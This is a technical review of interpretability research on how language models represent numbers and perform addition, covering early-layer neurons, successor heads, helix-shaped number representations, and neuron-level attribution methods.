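No one appears to have replicated the result on a model released in 2025 or 2026. GPT-J was released in 2021 and Llama-7B in early 2023, and both are small and weak by current standards. Newer models were trained on far more arithmetic, and many use different tokenizers, so their early neurons may well work differently.

Recent studies of individual neurons have mostly examined later layers of models from 2024. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the same neurons handle a problem written in symbols, in words and in Python code. They used three Llama-3 models but examined neurons only at the final token, from layer 16 up. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B whose output vectors lie largely within the part of the residual stream that matters for the sum.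 The model got 86% of additions right with every other feed-forward neuron in that layer zeroed, compared with 95% normally.

Yu and Ananiadou showed that Llama-7B does badly without the selected early neurons, but they never tested whether those neurons are enough by keeping them and zeroing the rest in layers 0 to 15. The closest independent test of early neurons is by Nikankin and colleagues, who selected neurons in Llama-3-8B by a different method and concentrated on the first layer.

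## The view that the first layer completes the number's embedding

The embedding of "226" is a single entry in a table, and it may leave out much of what a model needs for arithmetic. On this view, neurons in the first feed-forward layer add the missing information, such as that the number is over 100 or ends in 6, and later layers use the fuller description. Nikankin and colleagues proposed this for Llama-3-8B in an appendix to their paper, which is mostly about later neurons that respond to patterns in the operands and favour matching answers.

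### Studying the first layer one token at a time

In Llama-3-8B, "226" has the same embedding at every position, because the model uses information about token order only inside attention. No attention head in the first layer brings in content from the rest of the sum, so Nikankin and colleagues could feed in single numbers instead of whole sums and record how strongly each first-layer neuron responded. A neuron in layer 12 could respond differently to "226" in every sum, because a dozen layers of attention could have brought in content from other tokens by then.

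This is an approximation, because layer 0's attention still adds something to the residual stream, even if only from the token itself and the start-of-text marker. It is exact in models with parallel layers, such as GPT-J and Pythia.

If the layer's response depends only on the token $t$, a researcher can compute it once and add it to the embedding $e_t$:

$$\tilde{e}_t = e_t + F^0(e_t)$$

The term "effective embedding" for such a vector comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small. The paper's reason for the idea is specific to that model, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The direct route from input to output therefore compares two rows of that matrix and, apart from scaling, gives "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York". Such scores are no use for predicting text, so the model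 would benefit from recoding its tokens early.

McDougall and colleagues used only the layer's output, $F^0(e_t)$, without the original embedding. To justify this, they ran GPT-2 Small on 3,000 web documents and subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream right after the first feed-forward layer. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The layer's output also worked as input to the head they were studying, which suppresses tokens it attends to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most when given this input.

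So the first layer of GPT-2 Small seems to replace the embedding more than complete it. This may not be true of Llama-3-8B, which has separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. Nikankin and colleagues borrow the term but don't report a deletion test, so it is unclear whether later layers of Llama-3-8B still use the original embedding of "226".

### The first-layer neurons that matter in Llama-3-8B

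To find out which neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues patched each first-layer neuron with its activation from a different sum. They averaged the effect on the answer over the two operand positions and the operator position. Only a few neurons had a large effect.

They then tested whether those few neurons were enough. In each layer from 16 up, they kept the most influential 1% of neurons and mean-ablated the rest. They did the same in the first layer, but varied the number kept. Keeping about 1% there, roughly 140 of 14,336 neurons, already gave high faithfulness.

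This concentration is striking, but mean ablation is a mild test because it preserves whatever the other 99% of neurons contribute to every sum alike. The result therefore shows that about 140 neurons carry most of the information that differs between sums. Some of that information may concern the operator, because the ranking includes the operator's position and the replacement sum could have a different operation. Nikankin and colleagues also describe ablating neurons only in the first layer and from layer 16 up, which leaves the feed-forward layers in between intact. They don't list this experiment among those they repeated in other models.

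To see what the influential neurons respond to, they passed the numbers from 0 to 300 through the model one at a time. They give three examples:

- Neuron 6,206 activates for numbers near 17 or 170.
- Neuron 7,101 activates for numbers greater than 100.
- Neuron 8,969 activates for numbers that end in 8.

From these patterns, they hypothesise that each first-layer neuron adds some numerical information to the token's embedding, which later neurons can use. For example, a later neuron that responds when the first operand is between 100 and 200 could use a signal for "greater than 100" already in the stream.

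The examples fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a less interesting one, in which the neurons respond to how a number is written. The numbers 17 and 170 are far apart in value but start with the same two digits. Among the numbers from 0 to 300, those greater than 100 are almost exactly those with three digits. Ending in 8 is a property of a number's written form as well as its value. Testing the same neurons on "eight" or "VIII" would help distinguish the two explanations.

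When a neuron is active also does not determine what it writes. Neuron 8,969 activates on numbers ending in 8, but its output vector could in principle represent something else, and Nikankin and colleagues do not interpret the output vectors of these three neurons. An earlier study of a different task comes closer to interpreting what neurons write.

### Last digits and successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, with sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. To identify them, they took the first feed-forward layer's output for a token, applied a head's value-output transformation, and projected the result into the vocabulary:

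$$E_u\, W_O W_V\, F^0(e_t)$$

A head counts as a successor head if this gives the next item the highest score of any item in the sequence for more than half of the tested tokens.

Without the successor head, Gould and colleagues could predict the next item from the stream just after the first feed-forward layer less than 1% of the time. They mostly got common continuations, such as "time" after "first". Projecting the embedding of "3" in Llama-7B similarly gave "rd" and "quarters". So the first layer supplies a description of the item, which the head turns into the next item.

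To find out what the description contains, they decomposed the first layer's outputs in Pythia-1.4B with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a dictionary of directions, here 512 of them, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to one property. The training data were mostly the numbers from 0 to 500, along with number words, months, days and similar tokens.

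For each number, Gould and colleagues removed one feature at a time and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the next number in the successor head's output. They then grouped the numbers from 0 to 99 by last digit, so that 3, 13, 23 and so on formed one class. On average, 58.5% of the numbers in a class had the same most important feature. When they applied the successor head to such a feature alone, the output favoured numbers whose last digit was one higher than the class's. With the feature for 3, for instance, it favoured 4, 14 and 24.

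At 58.5%, a common feature is typical but far from universal. The autoencoder was also trained on only about a thousand number tokens, which is little data for 512 features. Gould and colleagues therefore looked for the same structure in two other ways.

First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a number's last digit from the first layer's output. The directions it learned resembled the autoencoder's features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. The probe also gave the right position in the sequence, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens that were not in its training data, including number words, months and Roman numerals. It failed on "January", "December", three days of the week and three Roman numerals.

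This is evidence against a purely spelling-based explanation, at least in Pythia-1.4B, since "February" contains no 2. Gould and colleagues found further evidence by learning two linear maps, one to extract a token's position in its sequence and one to extract the kind of sequence. Combining the position of "VI" with the sequence of "January" gave "June", although they had not used Roman numerals to learn the maps. The exceptions were I, V and X, which came out as 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet. The separation is imperfect, since the successor head gave the right next item only 12.5% of the time when they passed it the recombined vectors for Roman numerals.

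As a second check, Gould and colleagues ablated each first-layer neuron on the numbers from 0 to 99 and ranked the neurons by how much the probability of the next number fell. Many of the top 16 were active at regular intervals along the number line, most often every ten numbers. After the successor head's transformation, these neurons' output vectors raised the scores of the correct next numbers, so their outputs fit the numbers they respond to. One neuron need not represent a last digit alone, since the feature for 6 appears to be spread over at least two.

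Gould and colleagues also edited the features. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the first layer's output for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the successor head favoured "eighth". Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, as long as the new digit was higher than the old one. Edits to a lower digit often failed. For example, changing the 5 in 35 to a 3 should lead the head to 34, but "43" scored high instead. They attribute this to a bias in the head towards larger numbers, which the last-digit features don't explain. The edits also failed for days and letters, so the features are not a general code for order.

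This is stronger evidence than the three neurons in Llama-3-8B provide that the first layer's output contains numerical features and that a later component can use them. Similar features appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a medium-sized GPT-2 model. But counting up by one is much simpler than adding two arbitrary numbers, and a head that only counts up may depend more on last digits than the heads used for "226-68=" do.

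The evidence also leaves open whether the first layer adds the last digit. The autoencoder and the probe both use the first layer's output, so they would succeed equally well if the last digit were already in the embedding. Whether the embedding contains it may depend on training. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a probe on the number embeddings of a transformer trained on nine-digit addition identified the last digit 84% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained on three-digit addition, which is about what guessing would give.

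### How much an operand's processing depends on context

An effective embedding depends only on the token. The term therefore describes early processing well only if the model processes "68" in much the same way in "226-68=" as in any other arithmetic problem. This has to be tested on the second and later operands, because only the start-of-text marker comes before the first.

Nikankin and colleagues cut earlier attention into the operands without harming the circuit. For the second operand, the cuts covered layers 0 to 14. But the test involved only the three heads that serve all four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each need about six heads for high faithfulness, while multiplication needs 20, and some of the extra heads may carry information from more than one token.

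Besides averaging each token's vector over other sums, Mamidanna and colleagues tried three ways of removing context more thoroughly in Llama-3-8B:

- They ran each token through the early layers alone, with only the start-of-text marker before it.
- They kept the sum together but let each token attend only to itself and that marker.
- They took the average over random text instead of over other sums.

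Each of these reduced performance to zero. Tokens in a sum seem to need something from their context in the early layers, even if they don't need the values of the other operands. Mamidanna and colleagues think it is general information, such as that the text is a sum with a certain structure. Averaging over other sums preserves that information, but isolating the tokens removes it.

The failures don't show that the operands need this context, because isolation also affects the operator and the end of the sum. If the last token is isolated for fifteen layers, the operator can't be copied to it in layer 2. The model could then fail to subtract 68 from 226 even if it had processed both numbers correctly.

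Another of their experiments partly avoids this problem. They let the last token attend to every token, while each of the others could attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker. On sums of three numbers, performance suffered if this restriction began at layer 6 or earlier, so some token before the last one must depend on context in the first few layers. That token might not be an operand, because the prompts also had separate tokens for the operators, the equals sign and several spaces.

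This seems to conflict with the harmless cuts that Nikankin and colleagues made. One possible explanation is that they made the cuts inside their circuit, where most attention heads already contribute only their average over many sums. Those averages would still supply the general context. If so, both groups removed information about the other numbers, but only Mamidanna and colleagues also removed the general context.

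*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) offers some indirect support for this division. Probes on a model's internal vectors could detect the structure of an addition problem early, while features of the arithmetic became prominent only from about layer 14 to 18. But probes can detect information that the model doesn't use.

The form of the question matters too. The simplified model of Mamidanna and colleagues, in which operands reach the last token only in layers 15 and 16, kept all of the full model's correct answers on prompts such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is". On short stories about cookies and snippets of Python, it kept at most 2%, though the full model answered over 99% of these prompts correctly. In such prompts, information about the operands probably takes a different route, perhaps through intervening words or variable names. This limits how far conclusions from bare sums extend, though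 it doesn't mean that the first layer treats "3" differently in a story.

The first layer's response to a number may well be close to a fixed function of the token, as the idea of an effective embedding requires. The case for this is weaker in the next several layers, where general context seems to affect at least part of the layers' summed output.

### How this view relates to scattered reinforcement

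Yu and Ananiadou worked mainly with Llama-7B, whose first layer cannot complete the embedding of 226 because the tokenizer splits the number into digits. Neurons that represent the whole number would have to be in higher layers. This may be one reason the two groups found neurons in different places, but it can't be the only one, since Yu and Ananiadou's neurons also matter for one-digit sums and in GPT-J, which keeps 226 as a single token.

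The features also differ. Neuron 4,072 in Llama-7B favours "three", "III" and "triple", which all refer to one number. The first-layer neurons in Llama-3-8B respond to properties that many numbers share, such as ending in 8, as 30 of the numbers from 0 to 300 do. The two kinds of feature are related, because a few shared properties together can nearly identify one number. If a number is near 170 and ends in 8, it is probably 168 or 178.

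Part of the contrast also comes from the methods. Yu and Ananiadou interpreted neurons by their output vectors, while Nikankin and colleagues used activations. Gould and colleagues used both, and their results suggest that the two accounts partly agree. They found first-layer neurons whose output vectors favour sensible numbers after an attention head transforms the vectors. These are essentially what Yu and Ananiadou later called hidden-interpretable neurons, except that here the head makes the favoured tokens the next numbers in the sequence.

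The disagreement about layers is harder to settle. Patching one layer at a time makes the first layer stand out, but it could miss a contribution spread across many layers, since each layer's part would be small. Keeping only 1% of the first layer's neurons left layers 1 to 15 intact, so reinforcing neurons there could have been active throughout. Conversely, layer 0 could account for much of the effect of Yu and Ananiadou's ablation.

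Both views could therefore be right. The first layer may write most of the numerical features, and neurons in the following layers may keep them strong until attention copies them to the end of the sum. The views conflict only if one of these steps is unnecessary. One could test this directly by leaving the first layer intact and mean-ablating feed-forward layers 1 to 15 at the operands. If the model could still do sums, the first layer would be enough to supply the information that distinguishes numbers, and reinforcement by neurons scattered across later layers would be at most a minor aid in that model.

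## The view that numerical features are spread over many neurons

Both accounts so far assign meanings to single neurons, such as one that favours "three" and another that is active for numbers ending in 8. Other researchers start from the residual stream, where 27 is represented as a vector with thousands of coordinates, and ask which directions in that space later layers use. Many neurons can move the vector in the same direction, and one neuron can move it in several directions at once. If they do, a single neuron's activity is only part of a pattern across many neurons, and researchers need to explain the whole pattern.

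### Numbers as points on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. To see how GPT-J represents a number, they ran it on the numbers from 0 to 360, each a single token, and recorded the residual stream after layer 0.

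For numbers up to 99, a vector's position along the direction in which the vectors vary most changes almost linearly with the number's size. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, also showed a repeating structure, with peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it depends only on the last digit, and a wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The period-2 peak is fragile, since it vanishes if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360, but later experiments suggested that the model does use the period-2 wave.

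Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves in one formula for the stream at a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers added 100 because its wave is large and our number system is decimal. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the linear term $a$ moves it steadily along a line. Together, these terms make a kind of helix. The matrix $C$, fit by regression, assigns each of the nine terms a direction in the residual stream.

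The number 27, for example, is 2.7 turns around the circle with period 10, at 252°, where the cosine is −0.31 and the sine is −0.95. On the circle with period 100, it is 0.27 of a turn around, at 97.2°, where the cosine is −0.13 and the sine is 0.99. The number 37 is at the same place as 27 on the first circle but at 133.2° on the second. The number 28 is 36° past 27 on the first circle but only 3.6° past it on the second. The first circle therefore gives the last digit, and the second gives the approximate size.

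A model could in principle add with the line alone, but small errors would make the answer wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7% of the variance along it, then added numbers by adding positions on the line. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80%. Neighbouring numbers are much further apart on the shorter circles, so the same amount of noise causes fewer mistakes.

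A good fit does not show that the model uses what the formula describes, so they tested this directly. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand, replaced the stream at that operand with the *fitted* vector for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared this with patching in the real vector, a polynomial fit, and the real vector's first nine principal components, the directions along which the number vectors vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

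| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $x-a=0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the real vector's effect, though it uses only nine of 4,096 directions. Removing those nine directions from the stream does about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

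Two controls make it unlikely that the helix formula works only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked for the other 20%, and one fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect. The first control is good evidence that the numbers share a pattern, because unrelated facts about individual numbers would not predict the vectors of numbers left out of the fit.

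In the last row of the table, the model only has to repeat the number to solve $x-a=0$, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect. GPT-J must represent something about numbers that the formula leaves out. Part of it could be the kind of content Yu and Ananiadou found, such as the link between "3", "III" and "triple", which has no obvious place on a helix.

### Layer 0 and the later layers of GPT-J

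According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J computes $a+b$ by first representing $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy the helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer. They call this the "Clock" algorithm because adding two numbers on a circle is like moving a clock's hand forward.

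Their evidence about neurons comes from the last token, where they estimated every feed-forward neuron's effect. GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts when they kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and mean-ablated the rest. For each of these neurons, they modelled $k_n \cdot x$, the input to the neuron's nonlinear function, as a sum of linear and periodic terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones kept roughly 75% of the performance. The terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in $a+b$ dominate from layer 19 on.

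The neurons that act at the end of the addition seem to read from a helix, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not isolate the computation that combines two helices into one. The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. The helix for its operands has a causal effect, but the helix for $a+b$ explains less of what happens at the last token, perhaps because the model has gated neurons and also uses other methods.

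They say much less about early feed-forward layers. Their one relevant result is that a helix fitted to the residual stream after layer 0 restored the answer much better than one fitted to the embedding. They take this as support for Nikankin and colleagues' finding that layer 0 matters for numbers.

Patching in the *real* embedding would restore the answer completely, because it is equivalent to typing a different number, so the shortfall must come from what the fit leaves out. This could explain the jump in two ways. The embedding may hold part of the numerical information in some other form, which layer 0 converts into the helix, or layer 0's neurons may respond badly to a vector that lacks everything else a real embedding contains. The neurons build the helix only if the first explanation is right. Either way, the account includes no particular role for the feed-forward layers between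 layer 0 and the transfer, where many of Yu and Ananiadou's reinforcing neurons could be.

### Which models learn usable periodic features

*Convergent Evolution* gives a reason not to rely on Fourier peaks alone. It found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The peaks even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, so anything that tracks frequency will show a period of 10.

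A more useful question is whether the numbers that share a last digit form a group that a linear classifier can pick out. The paper proves that a peak is necessary for this but not sufficient, using embeddings with a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

Let $A = 5$. If $B = 0.03$, then 27 is at 35.06, 37 is at 35.09, and 28 is at 40.06. Numbers with the same last digit cluster, so the digit is easy to read off. If $B = 50$, then 27 is at 135, 37 is at 185, and 28 is at 140. The last digits now repeatedly cycle from 0 to 9 along the line, and a linear classifier can do little better than guess. The peak is the same size in both cases because it depends only on $A$.

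The same thing happens in trained networks. The study trained several models of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A linear classifier identifying last digits from a transformer's embeddings scored 85, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a larger peak at period 10 but scored about 0. Adding residual connections, which give the network a residual stream, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

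The training text matters too. The next table shows the transformer's score for last digits after changes to the data or to how much of it the model could use at once.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each stretch of text | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number in each stretch of text | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for those of another document | 28.8 |
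| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | about 0 |

The peaks remained after every change, so separable digits seem to come from several sources, including the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, also made a difference. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW.

Training on arithmetic can also produce this structure. A model that learns nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, which favors representations that repeat. When the whole sum fits in one token, the model doesn't need such representations, and whether it learns them depends on the optimizer and the random starting point. This explains the difference in how readable the last digit is between the models trained on nine-digit and three-digit addition. The periods also depend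 on the number base, since a model that learned to add in base 15 had periods of 3, 5 and 15.

This criticism mostly doesn't affect Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument, because they intervened on the model as well as observing the peaks. A more important finding for early neurons is that linear classifiers recovered a number modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from its embedding, in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The last digit is therefore available before any feed-forward neuron acts. It could still make up only a small part of the embedding, which would fit with the poor results of patching a helix there.

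### More features than neurons

Periodic features are one reason to look beyond single neurons. Another is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features that use these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another slightly, which is tolerable as long as few are active at once. Similarly, a layer with 16,384 neurons could represent many more features than that by using a different combination of neurons for each feature, and most neurons would then respond to several unrelated things.

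Researchers who expect superposition often replace neurons with learned units. A transcoder is a network that imitates a feed-forward layer using far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. One unit can then represent a feature that many layers build up together.

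Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to study simple addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in an 18-layer toy model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ameisen's team found features for the last digit of the sum, its tens digit and its approximate size. One was active when the sum ended in 5, whatever the operands were. These features are clean and recognisable, but they describe the answer, so they are more relevant to how the model finishes a sum than to what early neurons do when the model reads "27".

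The method also has drawbacks. A transcoder only approximates the layer it imitates, and the remaining error has no interpretation. Training can also split one property over several units. Arora and colleagues add that Ameisen and colleagues did not apply the same gradient-based tracing to the model's own neurons, which would be the most direct comparison.

### Tracing sums through the model's own neurons

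Arora and colleagues made that kind of comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, and they argue that neurons have looked worse than they are for two reasons.

One reason for this view is that earlier studies often examined the output of a feed-forward layer, coordinate by coordinate. Each of those coordinates belongs to the residual stream and mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead and needed about a hundred times fewer units to explain the same behaviour. The helix's directions also run across the stream's coordinates, but a few neurons with suitable output vectors could write them.

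The other reason is the attribution method. Arora and colleagues used one called RelP, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record every activation.
2. Hold the nonlinear parts fixed at the values they had on that prompt. These are the attention weights, the scaling factors in layer normalisation, and the squashing part of each neuron's gate.
3. Compute the gradient of the output score with respect to each neuron's activation in this simplified model.
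4. Multiply the gradient by the activation, or by the difference between the activation and its value on a contrasting prompt.

In symbols, with $v$ for a neuron's activation, $\Delta v$ for its difference from the baseline and $m$ for the output score,

$$\text{attribution}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where the derivative belongs to the simplified model. Gated neurons need a correction, because even with the squashing part fixed they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the two are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but the gradient method credits 12 to each and arrives at 24. RelP halves the gradient here, so the credit adds up to the right total. It needs one backward pass through the model, while the more common method of integrated gradients took ten in these experiments.

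In the main test of sparsity, the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, then tested sets of them on 40 other pairs, mean-ablating everything outside the chosen set. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the full model's performance, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Getting similar results with sparse autoencoders took about the same number of features.

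This is good evidence against the assumption that neurons are always a poor unit of analysis, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons would be enough for addition, because a verb is either singular or plural, while a sum of two numbers below 100 has 199 possible values. The 4,587 neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark kept in GPT-J are a closer guide to how many addition needs. They are a small share of the model's neurons, but far too many to examine one by one.

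For addition, Arora and colleagues tested whether single neurons match the features that the transcoders had found. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and computed each neuron's attribution on each sum. They then calculated the neuron's AUROC for a property such as "the sum ends in 7", which is the probability that a random sum with the property gives the neuron a higher attribution than a random sum without it. A score of 0.5 means that the attribution does not distinguish the two groups, and scores near 0 or 1 mean that it separates them almost perfectly.

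For each last digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.93. Neuron 11,237 in layer 28 reached 0.998 for sums ending in 2, with an average attribution of 3.67% on those sums and 0.00% on the rest. Results for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suspect that those neurons track the approximate size of the sum. To check whether such matches could arise by chance, they also looked for neurons that respond to the sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal addition. Those scores were only between 0.4 and 0.6.

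Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore match the types of feature that transcoders found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified such neurons by their activations. The new evidence is that these neurons contribute to the output, although for addition the evidence consists of attributions, without ablations to confirm them.

The neurons that Arora and colleagues list for addition are all in layers 18 to 31 of 32, not in the early layers. By that point, attention has brought the operands to the end of the sum.

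That is not evidence against early numerical neurons, because the test only checks properties of the sum and was unlikely to find them. Suppose a neuron at the first operand is active only for numbers that end in 7. Across the 100 possible second operands, the sum ends in each digit equally often, so if the neuron's attribution depended only on the first operand, it would score 0.5 for every last digit. The same holds for the tens digit. The same method could look for operand neurons if the sums were labeled by the operand's last digit instead.

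The method can find early neurons when they affect the model's answer. When Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. The "Dallas" group had one neuron in layer 0 that responds mainly to Houston and one in layer 5 that responds to various places in Texas. Rescaling this group's activations changed the model's top answer. Single early neurons can therefore carry recognisable information about an input word, at least when the word is a city.

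### How several neurons can carry one circle

An invented example shows how neurons that each respond to numbers ending in a particular digit, such as 7, can together build a circle with period 10.

Let $p$ and $q$ be two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream, and suppose the stream at a number $a$ contains

$$x = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10}\,p + \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10}\,q$$

Now take ten neurons, one for each digit $d$, and let neuron $d$ detect the direction

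$$k_d = \cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\,p + \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\,q$$

Then $k_d \cdot x = \cos\frac{2\pi(a-d)}{10}$. For $a = 27$, this is 1 for neuron 7, 0.81 for neurons 6 and 8, and 0.31 for neurons 5 and 9. If a neuron is active only when the value exceeds 0.9, then only neuron 7 is active, with an activation of 0.1, so it looks like a rule for numbers that end in 7.

Suppose each neuron's output vector is the same as the direction it detects, which makes it an enrichment neuron. When the number is 27, neuron 7 adds $0.1\,k_7$ to the stream, where $k_7$ is the point on the circle where 27 already is. The same happens for every other number, so the ten neurons together enlarge the circle by 10%. The stream then contains a stronger wave with period 10, although a researcher who examined a single neuron would find a detector for one last digit.

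With a lower threshold of 0.5, neurons 6, 7 and 8 all respond to 27, with activations of 0.31, 0.5 and 0.31. Each neuron now appears to follow a vaguer rule that covers three neighbouring digits. But their combined output still points to 27's position on the circle, because neurons 6 and 8 shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found score highly for sums ending in either of two neighbouring digits. Neuron 3,964 in layer 20 scores 0.91 for sums ending in 6 and 0.92 for sums ending in 7, and neuron 10,804 in layer 19 scores 0.90 for 8 and 0.87 for 9. We would expect this pattern if the neurons responded to a position on a circle, but not if the model used a separate rule for each digit.

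Neurons that respond to a range of numbers can arise in the same way from the circle with period 100. A neuron tuned to 20, with a threshold of 0.9, responds to every number from 13 to 27, so it looks like a detector for numbers around 20. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for numbers greater than 100 needs a different explanation, because 130 and 30 have the same position on all four circles. It may respond to three-digit numbers as a group. GPT-J, at least, seems to represent these separately, since the main direction of variation in its number representations shows an abrupt jump at 100.

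It is not yet known whether early neurons in a real model divide up a circle like this. Gould and colleagues came closest to showing it when they found periodic first-layer neurons in Pythia-1.4B. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their periodic formula only to neurons at the last token. Researchers could test how much of the pattern first-layer neurons produce by fitting the formula to those neurons at the operands and checking whether their output vectors lie along the helix.

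## Whether the neurons amplify a feature or create one

In the invented example of ten neurons and a circle, every neuron wrote the direction it detected, so the neurons could only strengthen what the residual stream already contained. Yu and Ananiadou describe real early neurons in much the same way, as reinforcing "three" at the token "3". Nikankin and colleagues instead describe first-layer neurons as adding information. Distinguishing amplifying from creating requires both a neuron's activation and its output vector, and each description relies on only one of them.

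Let $f$ be a direction of length 1 that represents a feature. Before neuron $n$ acts, the stream contains $f \cdot x$ of the feature, and the neuron adds $a_n (f \cdot v_n)$. The neuron amplifies the feature if three things hold:

- $f \cdot x$ is already clearly positive;
- the added amount is positive too;
- the activation $a_n$ is larger when $f \cdot x$ is larger.

The neuron creates the feature if $f \cdot x$ was close to zero before the neuron's output was added. Amplification also requires the neuron's activation to depend on the feature. A neuron that added the same amount of "three" at every digit would strengthen "three" at the token "3" but make "3" no easier to tell apart from "5".

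### Comparing what a neuron detects with what it writes

A neuron's weights provide a first test of whether it amplifies a feature or creates one, because they determine the directions it detects and the direction it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) applies such a test to every feed-forward neuron in 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models. The test uses no input text, and the calculation takes less than a minute per model.

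Gerstner and Schütze took the cosine of a gated neuron's output vector $v$ with each of its two detecting vectors, the gate vector $g$ and the input vector $u$. They treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeded 0.5. They ignored the sign of the cosine between $g$ and $v$ because reversing both $u$ and $v$ flips it without changing the neuron's behaviour. This gives six classes. The last column shows how common each one is among the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B.

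| Class | Cosine of input and output vectors | Size of cosine of gate and output vectors | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

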